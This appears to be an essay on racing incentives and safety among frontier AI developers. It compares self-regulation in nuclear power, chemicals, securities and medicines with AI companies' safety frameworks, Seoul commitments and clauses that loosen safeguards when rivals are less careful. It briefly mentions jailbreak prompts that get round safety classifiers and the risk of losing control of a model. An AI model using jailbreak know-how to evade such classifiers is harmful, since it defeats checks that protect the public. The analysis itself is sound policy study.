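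Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*. Each team then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with probability equal to the winner's *s*, and otherwise there is a disaster.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The teams settle at a Nash equilibrium, where no team would gain by changing only its own choice.

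Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All the teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. By lowering its safety by a small amount *ε*, a team raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning in place of a rival is worth *se*, so the gain is *εse*/*µ*. The cost is the extra chance of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is *ε*/*n*. Gain and cost balance when

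*s* = *µ*/(*en*),

or at complete safety if that number is above 1. Teams take fewer precautions when there are more of them or when they are more hostile. They take more when *µ* is large, because skill then mostly decides the race and cutting corners gains little.

If each team knows its own capability but not the others', weaker teams take more risks to compensate. If all capabilities are public, only the gap between the two best teams matters. The second-best team can overtake the leader only if its safety level is lower than the leader's by more than that gap. The leader can therefore keep a safety level equal to the gap divided by *e*, so it takes hardly any care when the race is close.

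The table uses these results to show the probability of disaster for teams with full enmity (*e* = 1) when *µ* = 2. At that value of *µ*, capabilities vary by twice as much as a team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

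More teams and more knowledge of capabilities usually make disaster more likely in this model. However, when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, extra teams reduce the risk because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took chances. With *e* = 0.5 and *µ* = 5, for example, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to about 1.3 percent. When enmity and *µ* are both low, it can also be safer for all capabilities to be public than for each team to know only its own. The risk is never higher when no team knows any capabilities, including its own, than in either of those cases.

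The result about information can be reconciled with the theory of fields, in which firms stabilise a market by watching one another, because the model contains no shared rule. When Gary's guests told one another their prices, the information helped them keep to a common policy. Without such a policy, knowing that a rival is close behind only gives the leader a reason to hurry. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can hinder the trust that an agreement needs.

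The information in the theoretical model is also about capability, not safety, so the model gives companies no reason to hide how carefully they work. In practice, information about capability and safety is hard to separate. A report that an AI system can help design a weapon warns the public of a danger but also shows competitors how capable the system is.

I would not carry the percentages over to real companies.

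The race happens once and has a single winner, while real developers release a new model every few months and can do well commercially in second place. Their customers will also pay for some kinds of safety, and developers risk being taken to court.

### When rivals might cooperate

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield considered the possibility of agreement in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They argued that competition could lead companies to invest too little in safety, but that companies need not be stuck there. Five conditions make cooperation more likely:

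- **High trust:** each company expects the others to cooperate.
- **Shared upside:** all of them gain a lot if everyone cooperates.
- **Low exposure:** a company loses little if it cooperates and the others do not.
- **Low advantage:** a company gains little by cheating while the others cooperate.
- **Shared downside:** all of them suffer badly if nobody cooperates.

The finances of late 2026 most directly affect exposure. A company that is short of cash and behind its sales targets would lose a lot by delaying a release alone, so OpenAI's exposure is probably higher than Google's. Anthropic's refusal to slow down on its own suggests that its exposure is also high, despite its cash. The shared downside may be the most promising condition, since a serious accident at one developer could lead governments to restrict them all.

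*To Regulate or Not* (2020), by The Anh Han and colleagues, models a race over many rounds and finds that private and public interests conflict only under some combinations of risk and timing. If one developer can win outright in a short time, those who ignore safety tend to win, and society is worse off. In a long race, society does better under some conditions if developers take more risks, so a uniform rule against risk-taking could do harm. How far this applies to frontier AI depends on how large one thinks the risk is.

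### Conflicts inside the firms

These models treat each developer as a single decision-maker. But a firm is also a coalition, and Fligstein expects its members to fight hardest for control while a market is emerging.

OpenAI nearly fell apart in November 2023. The board of the non-profit that controlled it dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Almost all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Altman was back within five days. Most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. They had the legal power to remove him, but the staff and investors supported him, and little of the company would have remained without them.

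According to OpenAI's summary, the law firm that later reviewed the dismissal concluded that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused it. The crisis is better evidence of a fragile coalition than of a split over safety among its members, although people often describe it as a fight between safety and profit.

A clearer dispute about safety followed in May 2024. Jan Leike, who jointly led OpenAI's research on controlling AI systems more capable than people, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He then joined Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded in 2021. Internal disputes at AI developers can therefore strengthen rival firms or create new ones, whereas it was harder for steel executives who disagreed with Gary to start a company comparable to U.S. Steel.

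Anthropic's founders have protected themselves against a similar revolt. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, a special class of shares lets them largely run the company indefinitely. Together with the employees, they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission. This makes the coalition more stable, but its commitment to safety depends heavily on what the founders want.

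Less dramatic conflicts may matter more from day to day. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies. Product teams were generally friendly and said they wanted to help, but the companies organised their work around launches. Advice that might delay a launch was at risk of being ignored, and its benefits were hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the working relationships that ethics staff relied on, and those who raised objections took a personal risk.

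The interviewees worked at large technology and consulting firms, so their experience may not apply to frontier developers. It still suggests that a company can neglect safety without any executive deciding to. Pressure to launch can also come from a company's own targets and bonuses, which a truce with its rivals would not remove.

### A field that is still emerging

Frontier AI has neither the settled ranking of companies nor the shared way of competing that Fligstein expects in a stable market. A different company became the most valuable independent developer in 2026, and the leading companies have disagreed publicly about how to make money. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February, and Anthropic mocked the decision in Super Bowl commercials.

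The companies have since become more alike. OpenAI's president said in November that most of its revenue now came from business customers, the market where Anthropic had built its lead. Fligstein expects firms to imitate whatever seems to work, so this could be the start of a shared conception of control. But in the short run this convergence probably makes competition harsher, because the two companies are giving up separate niches to pursue the same customers.

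Frontier AI is an emerging field, so skilled actors should still have room to shape its rules. It is not in crisis, because it has never had an established order to break down. If OpenAI ran out of money in 2027, that would fit the high failure rate Fligstein expects in new markets.

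## When have other industries made competition safer?

People who want shared rules for frontier AI often point to older industries. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI, planned in 2026, is modelled on the American brokers' self-regulator. Nuclear power, chemicals, securities and medicines are better comparisons than steel, because steel's rules protected prices and nobody expected them to protect the public. In each of the other four industries, a disaster or scandal led to new rules whose stated purpose was to protect outsiders from the industry's failures.

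| | Nuclear power | Chemicals | Securities | Medicines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Bhopal, 1984 | Stock market crash, 1929 | Poisonings, 1937; thalidomide, 1961 |
| Who organised the rules | Utility executives | A trade association | Dealers and Congress | Congress |
| How anyone checked compliance | Inspections by people from other plants | Self-assessment, later outside audits | Examinations by the self-regulator | Clinical trials, which a regulator reviews |
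| What cheating cost | Embarrassment before peers, possible shutdown | Very little | Fines, suspension, a ban from the industry | No right to sell the drug |
| What the state did | Licensed and inspected every plant | Left the programme alone | Made membership compulsory and supervised it | Set and enforced the rule |
| Measured result | Far more reliable plants, for uncertain reasons | No less pollution, perhaps fewer accidents | Many repeat offenders | Ineffective drugs removed, fewer new ones |

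### Nuclear power

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission told the industry to set and enforce its own standards, alongside strict federal rules. That December the utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), whose board consists mainly of their chief executives. The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), continued its own inspections.

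The title of Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) comes from a remark by INPO's founding chairman that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." The utilities depended on each other financially as well as politically. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of every other reactor have to contribute. These retrospective premiums could reach $5 million per reactor in 1979 and more than $150 million by 2024, and the NRC has examined their potential burden for Congress. Jack Devanney, an engineer who blogs about nuclear power, calls the arrangement a "suicide pact". He adds that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance, which, if true, makes membership effectively mandatory.

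After the 2010 spill, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. At the time, INPO inspected each of the 66 US nuclear sites every two years. About twenty people spent two weeks reviewing a plant's records and two more at the plant. About a third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for up to two years, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. They watched operators handle simulated emergencies and looked at how departments worked together. INPO discouraged them from simply working through a checklist.

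INPO then graded each site from 1 (best) to 5. It kept the grades from the public, but once a year its president gathered the 26 chief executives in private and told them every site's grade. Any executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it at the meeting. A 5 meant shutting the plant down, though no site had received one since the late 1980s.

The meeting is meant to keep the person who controls the budget focused on safety. In Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), Michael Morris, chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was going on at his company's two nuclear reactors but was less clear about two of its coal-fired units.

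Embarrassment does not always work. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty, and the owner's two top executives left the following year, after a scathing letter from INPO. INPO also meets the NRC four times a year and tells it about serious problems at particular plants. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), counted two cases in which INPO had given the NRC its own assessment of a plant, one of which ended in a shutdown order.

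American reactors have become more reliable. They produced about 56 percent of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66 percent in 1990 and 88 percent in 2000, and have stayed around 90 percent or higher since. Unplanned automatic shutdowns at a typical reactor fell from about seven a year in 1980 to fewer than one by 2000. In its chapter of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), INPO reports that far fewer plants now receive its lower grades, though this is INPO's assessment of its own work.

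It is hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. Every utility joined at about the same time, so there are no non-members to compare. The NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience, and some of the worst plants closed. Competition may even have helped. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram's *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (2012) found that reactors' operating performance rose by about 10 percent as states deregulated electricity and specialist companies bought the plants.

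Reliability is also only a rough guide to safety. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the reactor vessel's steel lid, almost to its thin inner lining. Both INPO and the NRC had missed it. INPO began special inspections for such leaks the next year, according to the NRC report. Since 2021 it has alternated full reviews with smaller visits, and a team visiting a good plant can have as few as four members. Smaller visits save effort, but they could miss problems at plants with good reputations, as Davis-Besse had.

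Rees considered INPO highly successful, but King and Lenox report his reservations that the utilities were few, that regulation had reduced competition among them, and that the NRC was a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". A utility in the 1980s usually had a regional monopoly, and state officials let it charge customers for approved costs. It could therefore lend its best engineers to another company without losing customers. INPO is good evidence that companies can inspect one another closely, but weaker evidence that direct rivals would do so.

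### Chemicals

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American chemical companies found that most of the public did not distinguish between them. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent between 1980 and 1990. In 1989 its main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted Responsible Care, a programme that had begun in Canada, and required every member to take part.

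Responsible Care's six codes contained more than 100 management practices, on matters such as pollution, worker safety and emergency planning. Companies had to have procedures for reducing pollution, but they chose their own targets and assessed their own progress. Their chief executives signed the assessments. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote.

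Only about 130 of some 1,500 chemical firms took part in 1990, but they owned roughly a third of the plants. Researchers could therefore compare participants with other firms. King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996, using the emissions they had to report to the government's Toxics Release Inventory. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and calculated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit.

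The companies that joined were already dirtier than this benchmark, and they then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, but few companies joined or left during the period, so this test had limited power to detect an effect. Members did not improve faster in either test. Meanwhile, toxicity-weighted emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly half, so a member could truthfully advertise large reductions that its membership had not caused.

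Members might still have differed from other companies in ways King and Lenox could not measure. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to solve this problem with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Their method relies on companies joining Responsible Care on behalf of all their plants. Suppose local officials force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining now costs Dow less, so it is more likely to join. If it does, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member's plant although nothing there has changed. If pollution at plants like the one in Louisiana then differs from that at similar plants elsewhere, membership is the likely reason.

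By this method, members' plants emitted 15.9 percent more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants of non-members. The exact figure is uncertain, but the finding that membership did not reduce pollution is firmer. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier version with a smaller sample, found no effect on pollution per employee in most tests, and several tests showed an increase of 7 to 9 percent in toxic air pollution.

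Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership in the self-regulation programme cut serious accidents by 69 percent, or about three a year per 100 plants. When they matched member plants with similar non-member plants, the estimated reduction fell from about three to 0.66. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, a presentation of this research, reported that the larger estimate was significant only at the 10 percent level and that the effect on fatal accidents was not significant. The data included only 304 accidents, so I would treat the benefit as plausible but not settled.

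Finger and Gamper-Rabindran give a sensible explanation of why members might prevent accidents but still pollute. An accident is expensive for the company that has it, and closer attention from managers can prevent some accidents cheaply. Cutting pollution usually requires new equipment, and the law did not restrict several of the chemicals in the inventory, so a company could save little by emitting less of them.

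The clearest benefit of Responsible Care went to shareholders. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), Barnett and King examined 92 accidents at chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000. Across 735 companies with chemical operations, they measured how far share prices moved from their expected level in the five days after an accident at another company. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other firms in the same line of business about 0.3 percent of their value. The loss rose to about 1.1 percent between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, and was negligible after that.

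The improvement came about because accidents at member companies did less damage to other companies' shares than before. Membership gave a company no extra protection when another company had an accident. Barnett and King think communication was responsible. Members gave thousands of plant tours and released information quickly after an accident, so investors had less reason to treat one company's accident as evidence about all the others. Barnett and King also checked whether memories of Bhopal had simply faded, and found no good evidence that they had. Other changes around 1990 could still have contributed.

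In Fligstein's terms, this is success, because rivals' mistakes had come to threaten each company's survival and a shared programme reduced that threat. But the companies achieved it without polluting less. Their industry could become more stable without becoming safer because the resource they were protecting was their shared reputation, which a trade association can improve by working on public opinion. Fishermen who agree to limit their catch are protecting the fish stock itself, which publicity cannot restore.

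### Securities

After the crash of 1929, Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to supervise the stock market. The SEC could watch a few exchanges, but thousands of dealers traded outside them. These dealers had written a code of fair competition under the New Deal. The code lost its legal force in 1935, and many of them wanted it back. In 1938 Congress let them form a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body supervised by the SEC that writes and enforces rules for its members. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) began work the following year. William O. Douglas, then chair of the SEC, said the government would keep a loaded shotgun behind the door, meaning that it would step in if the industry failed to regulate itself.

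Membership in the NASD was voluntary at first, but its rules required members to treat non-members like ordinary customers, so firms that stayed out lost the discounts that dealers gave one another. In 1983 Congress made membership compulsory for nearly all firms that deal with the public. In 2007 the NASD merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees more than 3,000 firms and 600,000 brokers.

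FINRA examines firms' records and can fine, suspend or expel them. It can also bar a person from working for any member firm, which ends that person's career as a broker. The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules, inspects FINRA itself and hears appeals against its penalties. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel Alpine Securities before the SEC could review the decision.

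The dealers' association needed such supervision in the 1990s. William Christie and Paul Schultz found in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (1994) that dealers in 70 of 100 heavily traded shares almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. The dealers had come close to repeating what Gary's dinner guests did in steel, even though they had an official self-regulator. In 1996 the SEC concluded that the NASD had known about the practice and failed to act. The NASD agreed to spend another $100 million on enforcement over five years, and it separated its regulatory work from the stock market it also ran.

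The evidence on individual brokers is also mixed. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru studied the records of everyone registered with FINRA between 2005 and 2015. About 7 percent had a record of misconduct, such as a settled customer complaint or a regulatory penalty. These people were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44 percent of those who did found another job in the industry within a year, and some firms seemed to specialise in hiring people with misconduct records.

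These figures show that FINRA leaves many known offenders in the business, but not that it fails overall, because nobody knows how brokers would behave without it. FINRA also publishes brokers' disciplinary records, which let Egan and his colleagues count the offenders. Since 2022 it has been able to make firms with unusually bad records set money aside, so that hiring offenders costs the firm something.

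The SEC had a worse experience with a voluntary programme that, from 2004, let the largest investment banks assess their own risks. Its chairman, Christopher Cox, ended the programme in 2008 and called it "fundamentally flawed", after Bear Stearns and other banks had badly underestimated the danger of a fall in house prices. The National Commission cites this as a warning against self-policing without a regulator.

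### Medicines

In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. No law had required the company to test it. The next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. Then thalidomide, a sedative sold mainly outside the United States, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had kept it off the American market by repeatedly asking for more evidence. In 1962 Congress also required companies to prove in controlled trials that a new drug works, and prohibited them from selling it until the FDA had approved it.

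Fligstein pointed out that mandatory FDA testing shifts competition between drug companies from discovering products to getting them through the tests, which takes a great deal of money. Companies that succeed then compete in manufacturing and marketing. Companies still hurry, because the first drug of its kind often earns the most, but none can get ahead by skipping the trials. Patents reward successful companies with years of protection from copies. In 1984 Congress also restored part of the patent time lost during testing, which made careful trials less costly.

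The best evidence of what the 1962 law achieved comes from drugs already on sale when it passed. The FDA had cleared these between 1938 and 1962 on safety alone, and it then asked experts to check whether they worked. By 1984 it had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective, so nearly a third had competed for years without doing what their makers claimed.

The law also held back new drugs. Sam Peltzman, in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), found that the number of new drugs fell by more than half after 1962, and argued that patients lost more from this decline than they gained from the law. New drugs became scarcer in other countries at about the same time, so the law was probably not the only cause. Trials before approval can also miss harms. Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx for five years before withdrawing it in 2004, when a later trial showed that it raised the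 risk of heart attacks.

### Fligstein's forecast for biotechnology

Partly because of these trials, Fligstein predicted in 1996 that biotechnology would come to resemble the drug industry, and that large biotechnology companies would most likely "become drug companies or divisions thereof." Biotechnology companies had grown out of university laboratories, and nobody yet knew how the industry would end up organised. Some sociologists expected networks of small firms to last, because a firm with many partners would not collapse if one scientist left or one alliance failed. Fligstein thought the cost of getting through FDA tests would matter more than the supply of scientists, and drug companies already knew how to run trials, sell the products and deal with governments.

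Most of the leading biotechnology firms were either bought by large drug companies or became large drug companies themselves. Roche bought the rest of Genentech in 2009 for about $47 billion, Novartis took over Chiron in 2006, and Sanofi bought Genzyme in 2011. Amgen and Gilead stayed independent, with their own trials and sales forces, and bought smaller biotechnology firms.

The forecast was less bold than it looks because the takeovers were already under way. Roche had owned a majority of Genentech since 1990, and Novartis's predecessor Ciba-Geigy had bought nearly half of Chiron by early 1995. The wording also covers both absorption and independent growth, so the forecast would have failed only if the leading companies had remained research firms or collapsed.

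Fligstein also mentioned a hybrid, in which small firms discover products and drug companies test and sell them. He thought it less likely, but it became common below the top of the industry. In 2020, for example, the German firm BioNTech designed a Covid-19 vaccine and relied on Pfizer to run the large trial and distribute it in most countries. Fligstein's reasoning has held up better than his prediction, because a costly safety test favoured companies that could pay for it, whether they bought the smaller firms or partnered with them.

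### What separates the successes from the failures

Nuclear utilities, brokers and drug companies faced an outside authority that could stop them doing business. A chemical company that ignored Responsible Care risked, at most, losing its trade association membership. The National Commission describes a similar failure among electric utilities. After opposing regulation of coal ash, they adopted a voluntary plan to manage it, and the federal environmental agency stepped back from regulation. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash.

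Independent checks seem to need this power behind them. King and Lenox had hoped that informed outsiders could make Responsible Care work, and from 2005 the programme required every member to get third-party certification. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared 821 plants before and after the change and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (2018) also reports no significant effect on accidents across 1,136 plants. A likely reason is that auditors could confirm a company had the right procedures, but neither they nor the association punished bad results.

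Officials made matters worse by rewarding membership. *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?* (Li and Khanna, 2018) found that members of Responsible Care had fewer planned government inspections than other companies, and possibly more lenient ones. A company could therefore face somewhat less scrutiny by joining, whether or not it polluted less.

It also matters whether companies can opt out. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, warns that voluntary programmes can suffer from adverse selection, where they attract the companies that most need their good name, and from free riding, where outsiders share the better reputation without contributing to it. Drug trials and FINRA membership avoid both problems because they are compulsory. INPO membership was nearly compulsory too, if Devanney is right about insurance.

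In two of the industries, companies could also recover the cost of being careful. State officials let nuclear utilities pass their costs on to customers, and patents let drug companies earn back the cost of trials. Brokers had no comparable reward for honesty, and a firm could profit from hiring people other firms had dismissed. This may help explain why misconduct persisted in securities despite compulsory membership and real penalties.

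In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King offers a shorter list of what effective programmes have: outside pressure, impartial checks and a way to change their rules. FINRA has all three and still leaves repeat offenders at work, so these conditions are not enough on their own. Four American industries are also too few to show which condition matters most, especially since the conditions tend to occur together.

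Inspections and the threat of closure explain the difference between nuclear power and chemicals much better than social skill does. The organisers of Responsible Care were persuasive enough to spread it to 53 countries, and executives from leading chemical companies pressed laggards at industry meetings, much as nuclear executives did. But the chemical executives had only companies' self-assessments, while the nuclear executives had an inspector's grade for every plant. The owner of a poorly graded plant also knew that the NRC could close it.

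## Which safety rules have AI developers adopted from one another?

The frontier safety framework is the closest thing to a safety rule that frontier AI developers have adopted from one another. In it, a developer publishes which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and twelve companies had one by May 2025, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025). Most of these frameworks share a basic design, but some of the promises have weakened as it has spread.

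### How a framework works

A framework links a capability threshold, a level of ability that the company considers dangerous, to tests and then to safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, has one threshold for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses this threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage.

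Nobody can directly test whether a model would help someone acquire a biological weapon, so developers use substitutes. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic asked people to write plans for acquiring one. Those who had the model's help scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold then in force, so it applied the safeguards required at that threshold as a precaution.

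For models at this level, Anthropic runs classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers. It exempts some trusted users from them, and it pays outsiders to look for jailbreaks, prompts that get round the classifiers. It also protects against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In February 2026 it set itself the goal that its own methods for finding jailbreaks should match the hundreds of outsiders in its bounty programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that, by the company's own assessment, it met this goal in October, almost three months early.

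Anthropic's policy sets out its own plans beside its recommendations for the whole industry. For known weapons, Anthropic expects to meet both. For new kinds of weapon, it recommends security strong enough to withstand even well-funded attackers, roughly level 4 on a five-level scale from the think tank RAND, but promises only to extend its existing protections to more uses of its models.

Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold can require a lot of judgement, and the developer usually decides for itself. One of Anthropic's thresholds is for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. The company revised the definition in April and again in July 2026, conceding that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". On 9 November it published an assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. The next day it told investors that the company had met it, based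 on what it expected from future models rather than anything it had observed in current ones. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

### Who persuaded whom

The general approach came from ARC Evals (now METR), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, and Anthropic credited the group in the 2023 policy. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) also credits METR with a "crucial role" in popularising the concept.

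METR's proposal suited the companies much better than the main alternative. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, had asked every AI laboratory to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months, but no leading developer did. METR asked companies only to decide in advance what test results would make them stop. An executive who doubted the danger could agree because he expected the tests to find nothing, while someone who feared it could see the policy as a pause that would begin when tests found a danger. Delors had assembled the coalition for the single market in much the same way. This is the best evidence of social skill in the history of these frameworks, although METR was also asking for much less, since a promise to stop later requires a company to give up very little now.

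Before hosting the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government asked the leading developers to publish their safety policies, including how they would handle increasingly capable models. OpenAI replied that it was writing such a policy, and released it in December as its Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, a few days before the next summit, in Seoul.

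At the Seoul summit, which Britain co-chaired, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) reports that these drew on the three existing frameworks. Each company promised to publish its own framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. By September 2024 only four companies had published one: the three that already had frameworks and Magic, a start-up that builds coding tools. Most of the others followed by May 2025, with Meta, Microsoft and Amazon publishing theirs in the last days before the Paris summit. As with Delors's target of 1992, a public deadline seems to have mattered a good deal.

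Company leaders tend to give more credit to competition. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls his strategy a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he says that many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice, "almost without fail". This is plausible because AI companies compete fiercely for researchers, but Amodei is not a neutral source, and he refers to the practice only as "X" without naming an example. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the tactic but worries that applicants may praise X to get hired, which would give other companies a false idea of its importance. He also objects that Anthropic has to race towards more powerful AI to set the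 example.

Other developers also influenced Anthropic. Google DeepMind's first framework already had a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic added one in October 2024, and OpenAI began tracking AI self-improvement as a separate category in April 2025. Also in October 2024, Anthropic switched from its original system of sorting models into "AI Safety Levels" to capability thresholds with required safeguards, which was closer to both Google DeepMind's design and the Seoul text. The order of events does not prove copying, since these companies also hire one another's staff and read the same outside research.

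METR seems to deserve most of the credit for the idea, Anthropic for showing that a company could adopt it, and the British government for spreading it beyond the first three developers. This counts against Fligstein's Proposition 5, that the largest firms will write the rules. In 2023 Anthropic was far smaller than Google and had much less revenue than OpenAI, and METR was not a company. Fligstein could reply that the larger companies had no reason to resist a rule that burdened them so little.

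### Did the Seoul signatories keep their promises?

The Seoul commitments are stricter than most voluntary promises. Each signatory agreed to define the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable. If it could not keep a model's risks below that point, it would "not … develop or deploy a model or system at all", as quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Yoshua Bengio, who chaired an international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed this promise but said regulation would have to follow, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

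On 19 February 2025, shortly after the deadline, the watchdog group The Midas Project (2025) reported that most of the sixteen original signatories, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not fully kept the promise. xAI had published only a draft and did not release a full version until August.

By November 2025, four more companies had signed, but eight of the twenty signatories still had no framework, including all three from China. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six of the eight had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and Zhipu AI. The other two were IBM, which had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, whose framework covered AI that runs on its devices. The lack of a framework matters more at Zhipu and MiniMax, which were still training capable models, than at Inflection, which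 had already lost most of its staff to Microsoft.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria, drawing on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would still have scored only 52 percent, so developers can improve only so far by imitating one another. Low scores may be natural in such a young field, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. They also found many commitments too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company had kept them.

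By May 2025, few developers had agreed to outside reviews of whether they followed their own safety frameworks. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, published that month, identified Anthropic and G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, as the most notable that had. Anthropic's current policy provides for a review about once a year, but like Responsible Care's audits, the review covers procedures and not results.

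### Clauses that depend on rivals

The exceptions in these frameworks also spread from company to company. Anthropic's first policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency. In October 2024 it added a broader clause about less careful competitors, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI published their own clauses within six months.

| Developer and date | If a rival is less careful | Conditions |
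|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | It may lower its required safeguards | It must acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | It may not follow its own protocols | None stated |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It may relax its requirements | It must confirm that the risk has changed, announce the decision, avoid meaningfully adding to the risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the rival |
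| Anthropic, since February 2026 | It need not follow its recommendations for the industry | It still expects to carry out its own plans |

The companies reason that a careful developer adds little safety by withholding a dangerous capability that a careless one already offers. This can be true of a particular capability, such as help with a known weapon. The argument is less convincing for the risk that a company loses control of its own model, because each additional unsafe model adds another chance of an accident. The Seoul promise not to deploy models above a threshold included no exception for what rivals do.

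In principle, a clause like this could discourage cheating, because a developer that cuts its safeguards would expect the others to follow and wipe out its advantage. U.S. Steel's price cut of 1909 worked in a similar way. But the threat is a weaker deterrent in AI, because a price war hurts the steelmakers who started it, whereas much of the harm falls on the public if every AI developer lowers its safeguards. The developers' commitments could also all fail if one company stayed outside the arrangement.

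### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

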